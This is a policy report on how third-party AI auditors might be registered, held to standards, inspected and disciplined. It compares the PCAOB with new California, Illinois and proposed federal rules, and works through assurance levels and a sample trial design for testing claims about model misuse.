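In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine oversight regimes to see when public bodies do the checking themselves. They found more public involvement where the possible harm was large and uncertain, where checking was expensive, where the information was sensitive, and where a few companies dominated the industry. In US nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies judge the audits, help collect the evidence and check the auditors.

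Private auditors do most audits of company accounts, because the potential harm is relatively low, the information is less sensitive, and there are many companies to audit. This complicates copying the PCAOB for AI, because the most capable AI models may have more in common with nuclear plants than with company accounts.

Stein and colleagues would therefore divide the work:

- Public bodies, or specialists they appoint, would run the tests that concern critical risks, use sensitive information and need access to a model's inner workings.
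- Private auditors would examine developers' governance and much of their security, and run standard benchmarks that need no inside access. A public body would accredit these auditors and set quality standards for them, with consequences for failure.

The study describes what governments do but does not show whether it works, because Stein and colleagues did not measure how well each regime caught problems. Some of their measures are also crude. For instance, they judged public concern about an industry's risks by counting news search results. Political history may also explain part of the pattern.

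Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies might need hundreds of auditing staff for direct testing in a jurisdiction the size of the United States, and up to a dozen to examine a single threat. Many would have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70% of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration.

But an oversight board does not always save staff. Suppose there are five frontier developers and examining each one takes 40 people. A public body would need 200 people. Private auditors would need the same 200, and a board would need more people to inspect the auditors.

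If 5,000 employers each needed a bias audit that took one person a month, the audits would require more than 400 people working for a year. A board that inspected one audit in twenty, at a week each, would need only about five inspectors. Overseeing auditors therefore makes most economic sense where audits are numerous and fairly alike. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a board for their auditors needs a different justification.

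Several auditors with different methods may catch problems that a single official test misses. Auditors who work inside a company all year can also examine its internal models well before any pre-release test.

It also helps if the overseer did not do the original work. If the body that Hassabis proposes passed a model that later helped criminals attack a hospital, the body would have to investigate its own test. A board that had only overseen the auditor would have less to defend, though it might still have to answer for its standards.

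But if a board discovers a year later that an audit was poor, the model may already have caused harm. Details of a model's weaknesses would also reach more people, since both the auditor and the board would see them.

Direct testing may also be a better way to learn. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in aviation, life sciences and several other fields built up knowledge through continued access to information. This helped produce more standardised guidelines and, over time, allowed private auditors to do work that public bodies had done. A body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would at first have to pass or fail them using immature tests, but its staff could improve the tests from one model to the next.

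Dividing the work, much as Stein and colleagues propose, therefore looks better than relying on either approach alone. Public testers would examine the most dangerous abilities, and a board would oversee private auditors of governance and security. The board could also oversee audits of hiring tools and online platforms, which are more numerous and rarely involve national secrets. If the body that Hassabis proposes came to rely on outside auditors, it too would need someone to oversee them.

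### The proposals and the accounting board's four functions

The table shows what power each proposal would give a body over auditors, and which powers would apply to AI developers instead.

| Proposal | Registration | Standards | Inspection | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | Not among the board's listed tasks, though comparable schemes accredit auditors | Scope of audits, standards and independence rules | Board monitors auditors; method left open | Yes, for breaking the standards |
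| Commenters' idea listed by NTIA | Board assesses auditors' qualifications | None | None | Board rules on conflicts of interest |
| Manheim and colleagues | None | Guidance that the board keeps up to date | None | None |
| Brundage and colleagues | Accreditation | Baseline standards, with final approval by government | Yes, possibly by re-performance | Fines, loss of accreditation, referral to the authorities |
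| Hassabis | None for auditors; developers qualify as "Frontier Labs" | Tests for models | Body tests models, not auditors' work | None for auditors; a model that fails could eventually be kept off the US market |
| Stein and colleagues | Accreditation of private auditors | Quality standards for private auditors | Public body has access to auditors' information | Consequences for failure, not specified |

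## Registration: who may act as an AI auditor

Since October 2003, a US firm has had to register with the accounting board before it may audit a public company. The board's other powers depend on registration, because it can inspect and punish only registered firms and the people who work for them. In 2026 California and Illinois passed laws on who may audit AI, and members of Congress introduced a bill that would go further than either.

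### How a firm joins the accounting board's register

The duty to register falls on any firm that signs the audit report of a US public company or broker-dealer. It also falls on any firm that plays a "substantial role" in such an audit, which usually means at least a fifth of the work. Foreign firms must register too if they audit companies listed in the United States. The process runs as follows:

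1. The firm applies on a standard form. It names the public companies it audits and states what each one paid it for audits and for other services. It describes its quality control policies, lists the accountants who work on audits along with their licence numbers, and discloses any legal or disciplinary proceedings pending over its audit work.
2. The firm consents to cooperate with any request from the board for documents or testimony. It also promises to obtain the same consent from its staff as a condition of their employment.
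3. The board has 45 days to approve the application, refuse it or ask for more information. It may refuse if registering the firm would be inconsistent with the board's duty to protect investors and the public interest. The firm can ask for a hearing and can appeal to the SEC.
4. Once registered, the firm files a report every year, and a special report within 30 days of certain events, such as criminal charges. It also pays an annual fee. By law, fees must cover the cost of processing applications and annual reports.

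The consent to cooperate matters most because the PCAOB, a private corporation, cannot issue subpoenas itself and can only ask the SEC to issue them. A registered firm that withholds its files risks losing its registration and with it the right to audit public companies.

None of these steps tests whether the firm is good at auditing. The board doesn't need such a test because US accountants must already pass an examination and hold a state licence. AI auditors have no equivalent licence, so a register copied from the board's would lack the check on competence that state licensing provides for accountants.

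Most firms registered with the PCAOB do none of the work it oversees, but registration can still look like a mark of quality to an outsider. In March 2023 the PCAOB warned investors about "proof of reserve" reports, in which an outside firm vouches for a crypto company's holdings at one moment. These reports are not audits, and the board does not inspect them, even when a registered firm writes them. In February 2024 the board proposed a rule against false or misleading statements about registration, out of concern that firms were using their registered status to promote services it does not oversee.

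### California's registry of AI auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI audits on 9 September 2026. A statement summarised in MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) said the bills set the nation's first standards for such audits.

AB 1405 is the bill closer to the accounting board's register. Its final text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The bill requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open an AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

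An audit is covered if its purpose is to assess the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. California's frontier AI law, for example, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an audit of whether a developer does so would be covered. METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic probably would not be covered, because METR was measuring a trend rather than a control that the law requires.

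AB 1405 does not require anyone to commission an audit. An earlier version applied only to audits required by state statute, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) noted that no such requirement existed at the time. The final definition also covers voluntary audits, but it depends on the purpose of the work, so a developer might hire an unregistered firm for an "evaluation" that examines much the same things. The agency can adopt regulations and would do well to use them to close this gap.

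A registered auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Its report to the auditee must set out the scope, the results and supporting evidence, ways to fix any deficiencies, and whether the auditee followed its own safety protocols. It must also describe anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in access or evidence. These disclosures would have improved the hiring-software audits at HireVue and Pymetrics, though the law does not require anyone to publish the report. Auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years, three years longer than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires of accountants.

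The main conflict rules are these:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count.
- An auditor may not assess its own work, such as a monitoring system that it built for the auditee.
- People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the auditee until their part in it is over.
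- An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The legislature weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. The April 2025 version would have barred an auditor from joining the auditee for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, an auditor can start negotiating for a job with the auditee days after signing a favourable report. Developers compete hard for people who understand AI safety, so restricting these moves matters at least as much as banning auditors from owning shares.

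The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards as meeting its rules on independence and the contents of reports. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates. This spares accounting firms a second set of rules, but it leaves a body that specialises in accountancy to judge matters such as whether a test of a model's safeguards was adequate.

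For other auditors, the agency may investigate after it receives a report of a violation. It can remove the auditor from the registry after giving written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. It can also refer the case to the Attorney General. The law protects employees of audit firms from retaliation for reporting misconduct, which helps because they are the people most likely to know about it. But the law does not provide for routine inspections. Relying on complaints worked badly for New York City's bias-audit law, and an auditee has little reason to complain about a lenient report.

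AB 1405 lets the agency adopt additional professional standards on independence, competence and conduct, which registered auditors must then follow. Whether the registry comes to resemble the accounting board will depend largely on how the agency uses this power and whether the legislature funds inspectors.

The advertising rule may also mislead clients. Auditors must display their registration number on all advertisements for covered audits. The agency must state prominently on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but the advertisements need not say so. A client who sees only the advertisement may therefore take registration for an endorsement, which is the mistake that worried the PCAOB. Printing the disclaimer next to the number would easily fix this.

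### Independent verification organisations in California

Newsom also signed SB 813, which provides voluntary accreditation based on competence, whereas AB 1405 provides registration. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the Government Operations Agency designate an AI auditor as an "independent verification organisation" (IVO) if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing AI risks.

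The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and its procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The IVO must also be operationally independent of them, which could be difficult for evaluators who work in a developer's offices on its equipment.

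Grounds for suspension include poor documentation, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and any changes to its governance and funding. The agency would learn a lot about how an IVO says it works, but the law does not require the agency to examine any particular audit.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis described an earlier version of the bill in which certification by a private body would have given developers some protection from liability. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version that would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. Neither provision remains in the bill. If someone sues a developer over harm, a court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit does not settle the case.

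No developer has to hire an IVO, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. California therefore lets auditors work without being tested. AB 1405 requires them only to register before doing covered work, and SB 813 tests only those who apply to become IVOs. The state could later combine registration and testing by reserving the most consequential audits for designated IVOs.

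### Illinois requires the audit but keeps no register

Illinois is the first state to require large AI developers to have their compliance audited every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must hire a third party to check whether they have complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure.

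The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. In its report, the auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess internal controls in detail and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

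In return, the auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. New York City's law did not impose such a strong duty on the auditee. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises. The engagement file might therefore contain very little of the evidence an inspector would need to check the auditor's conclusions.

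Illinois does not approve auditors beforehand, so each developer decides for itself whether a candidate is competent. A developer that doesn't get an independent audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The state could presumably argue that an incompetent auditor's work did not count, but by then the year would have passed without a competent audit. The act sets no penalties for auditors, so one that does poor work for one developer can still work for another.

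### The federal proposals

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would override state AI laws for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of frontier developers, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

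Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues then introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte describes it as part of the same framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill has not become law, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that no AI bill that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

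The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of outside checker. Large frontier developers would have to hire a compliance auditor every year, on terms that closely follow the Illinois law. This auditor would not need a licence. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed IVO. These are developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

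Suppose a developer commits in its framework to one week of testing for biological risks before each release. The compliance auditor would check whether that week of testing took place, while the IVO would have to judge whether a week was enough. The IVO's task is harder, so the bill requires a licence for it.

To get one, an organisation would submit a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would set out its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the whole AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. This standard is far more demanding than the one the accounting board applies to audit firms.

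The Under Secretary could read an IVO's unredacted reports and supporting materials, and could order a further assessment to reproduce the IVO's findings. The bill would give the government enough access to review a regular sample of files, as the PCAOB does in its inspections, but would not require it to do so.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if, among other things, its methods became obsolete, it lost its independence, or models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk. In the last case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had not carried out.

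Fathom, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 813, supports this design because it lets competing organisations improve their methods and removes those whose work proves unreliable. This avoids fixing today's tests in law. But judging auditors by results is risky when disasters are rare. A careful IVO could lose its licence after an attack nobody foresaw, while a careless one could keep its licence for years because nothing went wrong. IVOs would also have a reason to recommend every precaution they could think of, so that after a disaster they could show they had recommended the right one. The accounting board asks whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, which is a fairer test of the auditor's work.

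Licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That might persuade more organisations to take on the work, but it would remove one of the penalties for getting an assessment wrong. The main deterrent would then be losing the licence, which would work only if the government were willing to revoke licences.

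### How the laws compare with the accounting board

| | Must the auditor join a list? | Who tests competence? | Who looks at the auditor's files? | What can happen to a bad auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting board | Yes | State licensing bodies, not the board | The board's inspectors, regularly | Fines, bans or loss of registration |
| California AB 1405 | Yes, for covered audits from 2029 | Nobody | The agency, if someone reports a violation | Removal and referral; the Board of Accountancy investigates accountants |
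| California SB 813 | No, designation is voluntary | The agency | Nobody routinely | Suspension or loss of designation |
| Illinois | No | The developer, when it chooses an auditor | Nobody routinely | No penalty in the act |
| FRONTIER Act: compliance auditors | No | The developer | Nobody routinely | Penalties fall on the developer |
| FRONTIER Act: IVOs | Yes, by licence | The Under Secretary | The Under Secretary, on request | Loss of licence |

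Only the FRONTIER Act's licence would let a single authority test an auditor, read its files and put it out of business. The licence would apply only to assessments of the largest developers. None of the state laws provides for routine inspection.

### A small nonprofit applies in California

Suppose an eight-person nonprofit in Oakland tests models for hacking abilities. In early 2029 a large developer asks it to check whether the developer followed its own published safety framework. Testing the model alone might not count as a covered audit, but checking the developer's processes against a framework that state law requires it to follow does. The nonprofit therefore has to register before it can offer to do the job.

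An AI auditor would send the agency its name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds (none are required) and a description of itself in no more than 500 words. The auditor would also send a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. It could redact trade secrets from the procedure.

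The agency has not yet set the annual fee, which must not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If that cost were $500,000 a year, split equally, each auditor would pay $10,000 if there were 50 of them and $2,000 if there were 250. A $10,000 fee would be trivial for an accounting firm but noticeable for a group of eight people, so a fee based on audit income would burden small entrants less.

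The conflict rules would probably burden the nonprofit more than the fee would. One of its engineers ran part of the developer's safety process until she left nine months ago, so she cannot work on this audit for another three months. Two others are busy elsewhere, which leaves five of its eight people for the job. The nonprofit also built a tool that the developer uses to monitor its models. It may not assess that tool, so it would need another auditor to examine the monitoring.

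AB 1405 bars interests that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, but it does not specify whether the nonprofit may accept free use of the developer's models, as METR has done at Anthropic. The agency should settle this before 2029, since an evaluator may need extensive access to models to stay competent.

If the nonprofit meets these requirements, it can do the audit, although nobody has checked whether people who are good at testing models are also good at auditing a company's controls. The law makes the nonprofit responsible for assembling a team with the right skills. The agency would also know much less about the nonprofit than the accounting board knows about an audit firm. AB 1405 does not require applicants to list their clients, the fees each one paid or any pending legal proceedings, or to consent to cooperate with investigations. Adding these requirements would take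 a small applicant perhaps a day or two of extra work and would give the agency much more information.

### Barriers to entry and the shortage of auditors

The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, argued against making private companies undergo audits when it wrote to California's legislators in 2025. It said AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct and the resources to carry out audits. An oversight board could supply the first two, so only the lack of resources is much of an argument against having one.

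Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported AB 1405, expected people to move into auditing once there was demand for it. It also thought a public list would help companies that had never bought an audit find an auditor. Both effects are plausible, but a list doesn't train new auditors. People who can judge a frontier developer's safety work are scarce, and the developers want to hire them too.

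Many small audit firms left the public-company market after 2002, and registration could likewise reduce the number of AI auditors. AB 1405 requires much less than the accounting board does, and its paperwork is unlikely to drive away many capable auditors. The FRONTIER Act's licence carries a greater risk of leaving too few. If only two organisations qualified, both would know that the government could hardly revoke one's licence without leaving some developers with nobody to assess them.

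The bill deals with part of this problem. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the government licenses the first one able to take on work. IVOs could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, so the Oakland nonprofit could run the hacking tests without preparing a full licensing plan. The rules on conflicts and qualifications would still apply to it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to entry.

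Illinois instead has a fixed start date for its audits, January 2028, whether or not enough competent auditors exist by then. That is a year before California's registry has to open. A shortage of auditors in Illinois would probably lead to weak audits rather than missing ones, because developers face a penalty for having no audit and can choose their own auditor.

It would make sense to keep basic registration cheap and open, while requiring auditors to disclose more and hand over files. They would have to pass a test of competence only for audits where a bad one could contribute to a catastrophe. For those audits, it would be better to offer new organisations a temporary licence to work under close inspection than to choose between fully approving and excluding them. The overseer could then judge them by their actual audits, which are better evidence of competence than a written plan.

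## Standards: what an AI audit would be held to

The new laws in California and Illinois require AI auditors to follow recognised standards or best practices. In accounting, such phrases refer to specific documents, but nobody has written equivalent documents for much of the work of an AI audit.

### Rules for companies and rules for auditors

Two sets of rules govern an audit of company accounts. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting principles that companies follow in preparing their accounts. The PCAOB writes the auditing standards, which cover how auditors plan their work, how much evidence they need and what they must record.

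For example, suppose a software company signs a three-year, $3 million contract in December. Accounting principles determine how much of that counts as this year's revenue. Auditing standards determine whether the auditor can rely on the company's copy of the contract or should also ask the customer to confirm it.

An audit's criteria are the rules that the company has to meet. An oversight board for AI could write auditing standards, but auditors cannot judge a company against criteria that nobody has defined. Under most frontier AI laws, developers write their own safety frameworks, and so they write much of the criteria. Brundage and colleagues conclude that frontier AI has no universally accepted set of criteria, and none detailed enough for auditors to use.

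It is also unclear how large a failure must be to matter. In accounting, an error is "material" if it would probably affect a reasonable investor's decisions, and auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit. Illinois auditors will have to explain material deviations from a developer's framework without a similar rule of thumb. If a developer promised two weeks of testing before a release but tested for nine days, two honest auditors could disagree about whether the deviation was material.

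### How the accounting board makes a standard

The PCAOB needed auditing standards as soon as it opened. In April 2003 it adopted the ones that the accounting profession had already written, called them "interim" standards, and began to replace them. A new standard usually goes through these steps:

1. The board puts the subject on its agenda. In June 2026 it invited public comments on its standard-setting for the first time, according to Bramwell (2026), in *PCAOB Updates Agendas for Standard Setting, Research, Rulemaking*. For a large project it may also publish a discussion paper, known as a concept release.
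2. The board publishes a draft and an analysis of its likely costs and benefits, and invites comments.
3. The board revises the draft and votes to adopt it.
4. The SEC publishes the adopted text, takes comments of its own and votes on it. The standard has no force without the SEC's approval.
5. Firms get time to prepare before the standard takes effect.

### QC 1000: seven years for one standard

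QC 1000 is the PCAOB's new standard on audit firms' quality control systems. It requires a firm to identify what could go wrong with its audits, put safeguards in place, monitor whether they work and report its own assessment to the board every year. The early dates below come from the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* (2024).

- **2019:** The board publishes a concept release.
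- **November 2022:** The board publishes a draft.
- **May 2024:** The board adopts the standard.
- **September 2024:** The SEC approves it by three votes to two, as CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard* reported. It is due to take effect in December 2025.
- **August 2025:** The board postpones it for a year.
- **June 2026:** The board proposes to relax it.
- **September 2026:** The board adopts the changes.
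- **2 November 2026:** The SEC approves the changes, according to Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.
- **15 December 2026:** The standard takes effect.

The interim quality control standards remain in force until that last date, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Delays Implementation of QC 1000 Until December 2026*. By then, they will have been in force for more than 23 years.

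Much of the delay came from disagreement about how demanding the standard should be. Peirce (2024), an SEC commissioner who objected to the approval, complained that every registered firm would have to design a quality control system that met the standard, even if it did no audits that the board oversees. Most registered firms do no such audits. Audit firms said that the detailed requirements raised costs without improving audits, and that global networks would have to work around differences from the international standard on the same subject. Some warned that foreign firms might give up their registration.

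Investor groups accepted the postponement but warned the board not to use it to weaken the standard, according to the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026). *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard* (Lynn, 2026) cites a Reuters report that SEC chairman Paul Atkins had pushed for the delay after hearing from audit firms. The postponement took effect immediately and the SEC took comments on it afterwards, so under these procedures a board can delay a standard far more quickly than it can introduce one.

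Several of the changes the PCAOB (2026) then adopted look harmless. Firms that do no relevant audits no longer need to design a quality control system. Firms can choose the date of their annual assessment, and must keep their quality control records for five years instead of seven.

Another change, the removal of a requirement for outside review, is harder to defend. The original standard would have required the firms with the largest audit practices to have someone from outside the firm review how they judged their own quality control. Ho reports in *PCAOB Scales Back Quality Control Standard Following Audit Firm Criticism* that this was one of the most contentious provisions from the start. The board voted unanimously to drop it before it took effect, so there is no evidence of whether it would have worked.

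Seven years would be far too long for a rule about how to test a model. The board published its draft of QC 1000 in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and any testing method prescribed then would have been obsolete long before December 2026. A rule requiring auditors to check their own work goes out of date much more slowly.

### Independence rules

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the SEC's rules limit the ties between auditors and their clients in four main ways:

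- An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets or run its internal audit, among other services. It may still sell most tax advice if the client's audit committee approves.
- The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave the account after five years and stay away for another five. The firm can keep the client indefinitely.
- If someone from the audit team takes one of the client's top finance jobs, the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year.
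- The audit committee, rather than the managers, hires the auditor and sets its fee.

The ban on other services reduces the money an auditor would lose by upsetting a client. Partner rotation helps too, because a partner who will lose the account anyway has less reason to protect it. But the client still hires and pays the firm, so the conflict of interest remains.

Some of these rules would transfer easily to AI. California's law, for example, bars AI auditors from assessing their own work. Partner rotation would have little effect for now, because METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are all less than five years old.

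Limits on financial dependence would be difficult to copy from other fields, where an auditor's independence is commonly questioned when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% from each. It would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

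Owning shares causes a similar problem. Many people who understand frontier models used to work at a frontier developer and still own shares in it, which are hard to sell if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them. A recent employee of the company could still do a narrow technical task on the audit.

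None of this deals with an evaluator's fear of losing access. When a US public company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the old one. A similar rule could require AI developers to report whenever an evaluator's access ends or shrinks, and whether the two sides had disagreed. Developers could still drop an evaluator who criticized them, but they would have to disclose it.

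### What AI evaluators have agreed so far

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has written AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. By their account, it covers the terms on which an evaluator works:

- The evaluator identifies itself, explains the scope of its work and discloses limits on what it could see or publish.
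- It discloses conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.
- Its pay does not depend on the result.
- It chooses its own methods and measures of success, instead of confirming tests that the developer has picked.

AEF-1 therefore partly covers what independence rules and reporting standards would cover, and it is easy to put into a contract. But an evaluator could satisfy all four points and still test too little to support its conclusion, and no authority can punish an evaluator that ignores them.

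Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe the depth of an audit. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | What it could catch | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model, through an interface like the one customers use; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
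| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; incident records; staff from several departments | Careless safety work; selective reporting of favourable tests | Problems in anything it did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
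| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As above, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

The levels measure how much confidence a reader can have in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards were poor. AAL-1 work would not count as an audit in some other fields. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

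METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length and its use of interviews and internal records, though it did not check safety practices. AAL-3 would need two things that do not yet exist: funding from someone other than the auditee, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit.

The levels are still too vague for an inspector to enforce. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests. If a company ran 60 tests and misreported six of them, an auditor who repeated three at random would have a 72% chance of missing all six. Repeating 20 would cut that to about 8%. Both auditors could say they had checked a sample, so an auditing standard would have to specify how large the sample should be, or how auditors should decide its size.

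### Auditing a claim about novice attackers

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives no meaningful help to a novice attacker, and hires an auditor to check. The claim is too vague to test, so someone first has to set criteria. They might define a novice as an adult with no security training, and the task as breaking into a practice copy of a small company's network within eight hours. Help could count as meaningful if the model raised the success rate by at least 10 percentage points.

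The choice of comparison group matters as much as the threshold. Novices with only a search engine will probably gain more from the new model than novices who already have last year's freely available models, so a developer free to choose the group could make the same model look more or less dangerous.

The auditor also has to know why the model is supposed to be harmless. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates assessments of a model's abilities from assessments of its safeguards. If the developer says the model lacks the ability to cause harm, the auditor needs a version with the safeguards removed. If the developer relies on filters, the auditor needs skilled people to try to get past them. A model that passes only the filter test could still be dangerous if someone stole it and ran it without filters.

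An auditor can test a model with written questions about hacking at little cost, but a good score does not show that a beginner could carry out an attack with its help. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, reports that attendees at a meeting on evaluation made a similar point, that public benchmarks do not always measure risk. A randomised trial would be more direct. The auditor would give the model to half of a group of novices and compare how many succeeded with and without it.

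The auditor should write down the threshold and the planned analysis before seeing any results. Otherwise, the auditor could run several analyses and report the most convenient one. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, requires evaluators to register their plan in advance and asks them to justify any later departure from it.

Here are two possible results:

| | Succeeded without the model | Succeeded with the model | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
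|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 10 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 5 points | −4 to 14 points |
| Large trial | 40 of 400 | 60 of 400 | 5 points | 0.4 to 9.6 points |

The small trial does not support the developer's claim, because the true effect could be as large as 14 points, which is above the threshold. A careless auditor might still report that the model gave no help, since the difference is not statistically significant. The large trial does support the claim, because it shows that the model probably helps a little, but by less than 10 points.

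Auditing standards could require the auditor to fix the threshold in advance, recruit enough people, make a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities and test the version that customers would use. An inspector could check these steps from the engagement file. The standards could not establish that 10 points is the right threshold, because that depends on how much risk the public should accept. A legislature or regulator should set the threshold, since the developer has an interest in a generous one and the auditor may want to keep the developer happy.

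The large trial would also be expensive. Paying 800 people $40 an hour for eight hours would cost $256,000, close to the low estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. The result might not stay valid for long, either. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions lapse when the assumptions behind them stop holding. A sensible standard might require a full trial for a major new model and cheaper automated tests after smaller updates, then another trial if those tests showed a large jump.

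### Can standards keep up with the models?

Brundage and colleagues, like Manheim and colleagues, hope to avoid box-ticking and outdated rules by keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting the methods change. Their example is AS 1000, the PCAOB's standard on auditors' general responsibilities, which the SEC approved in August 2024. It requires competence, due care and professional scepticism, whatever the client makes or sells.

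Some official work on AI testing follows the same pattern. The *Outline* for a proposed standard on AI testing from NIST, the US government's standards agency, puts specific methods in an appendix because they vary so much and some are immature. In August 2026 NIST also published a draft framework that helps organisations design their own evaluations instead of all using the same tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). However, results from custom tests are harder to compare, and a developer that designs its own tests may design easy ones.

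Standards should mostly set goals rather than methods, but QC 1000 is a reason for caution. After audit firms objected that the standard was too prescriptive, the board removed both a pointless fixed date and a potentially valuable outside review. The review was unwelcome to the firms, but it did not tie anyone to an outdated method.

A useful test of a detailed rule is whether a new generation of models would make it obsolete. A rule requiring auditors to use a particular set of 500 questions would soon be useless. Rules requiring them to set thresholds in advance, test the version in use and keep the raw results would probably last for decades, and they are specific enough for an inspector to enforce.

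Audit methods could go into guidance that the board's staff revise as models change. The PCAOB's staff publish guidance on its standards, including QC 1000. Auditors who ignored the guidance could argue that they had broken no rule, so the standard itself should require them to follow the current guidance or explain in the audit file why they did not.

A board could also measure whether its principles were precise enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If five auditors given the file on the novice-attacker claim split three to two, the board would know that this part of the standard needed a more exact rule.

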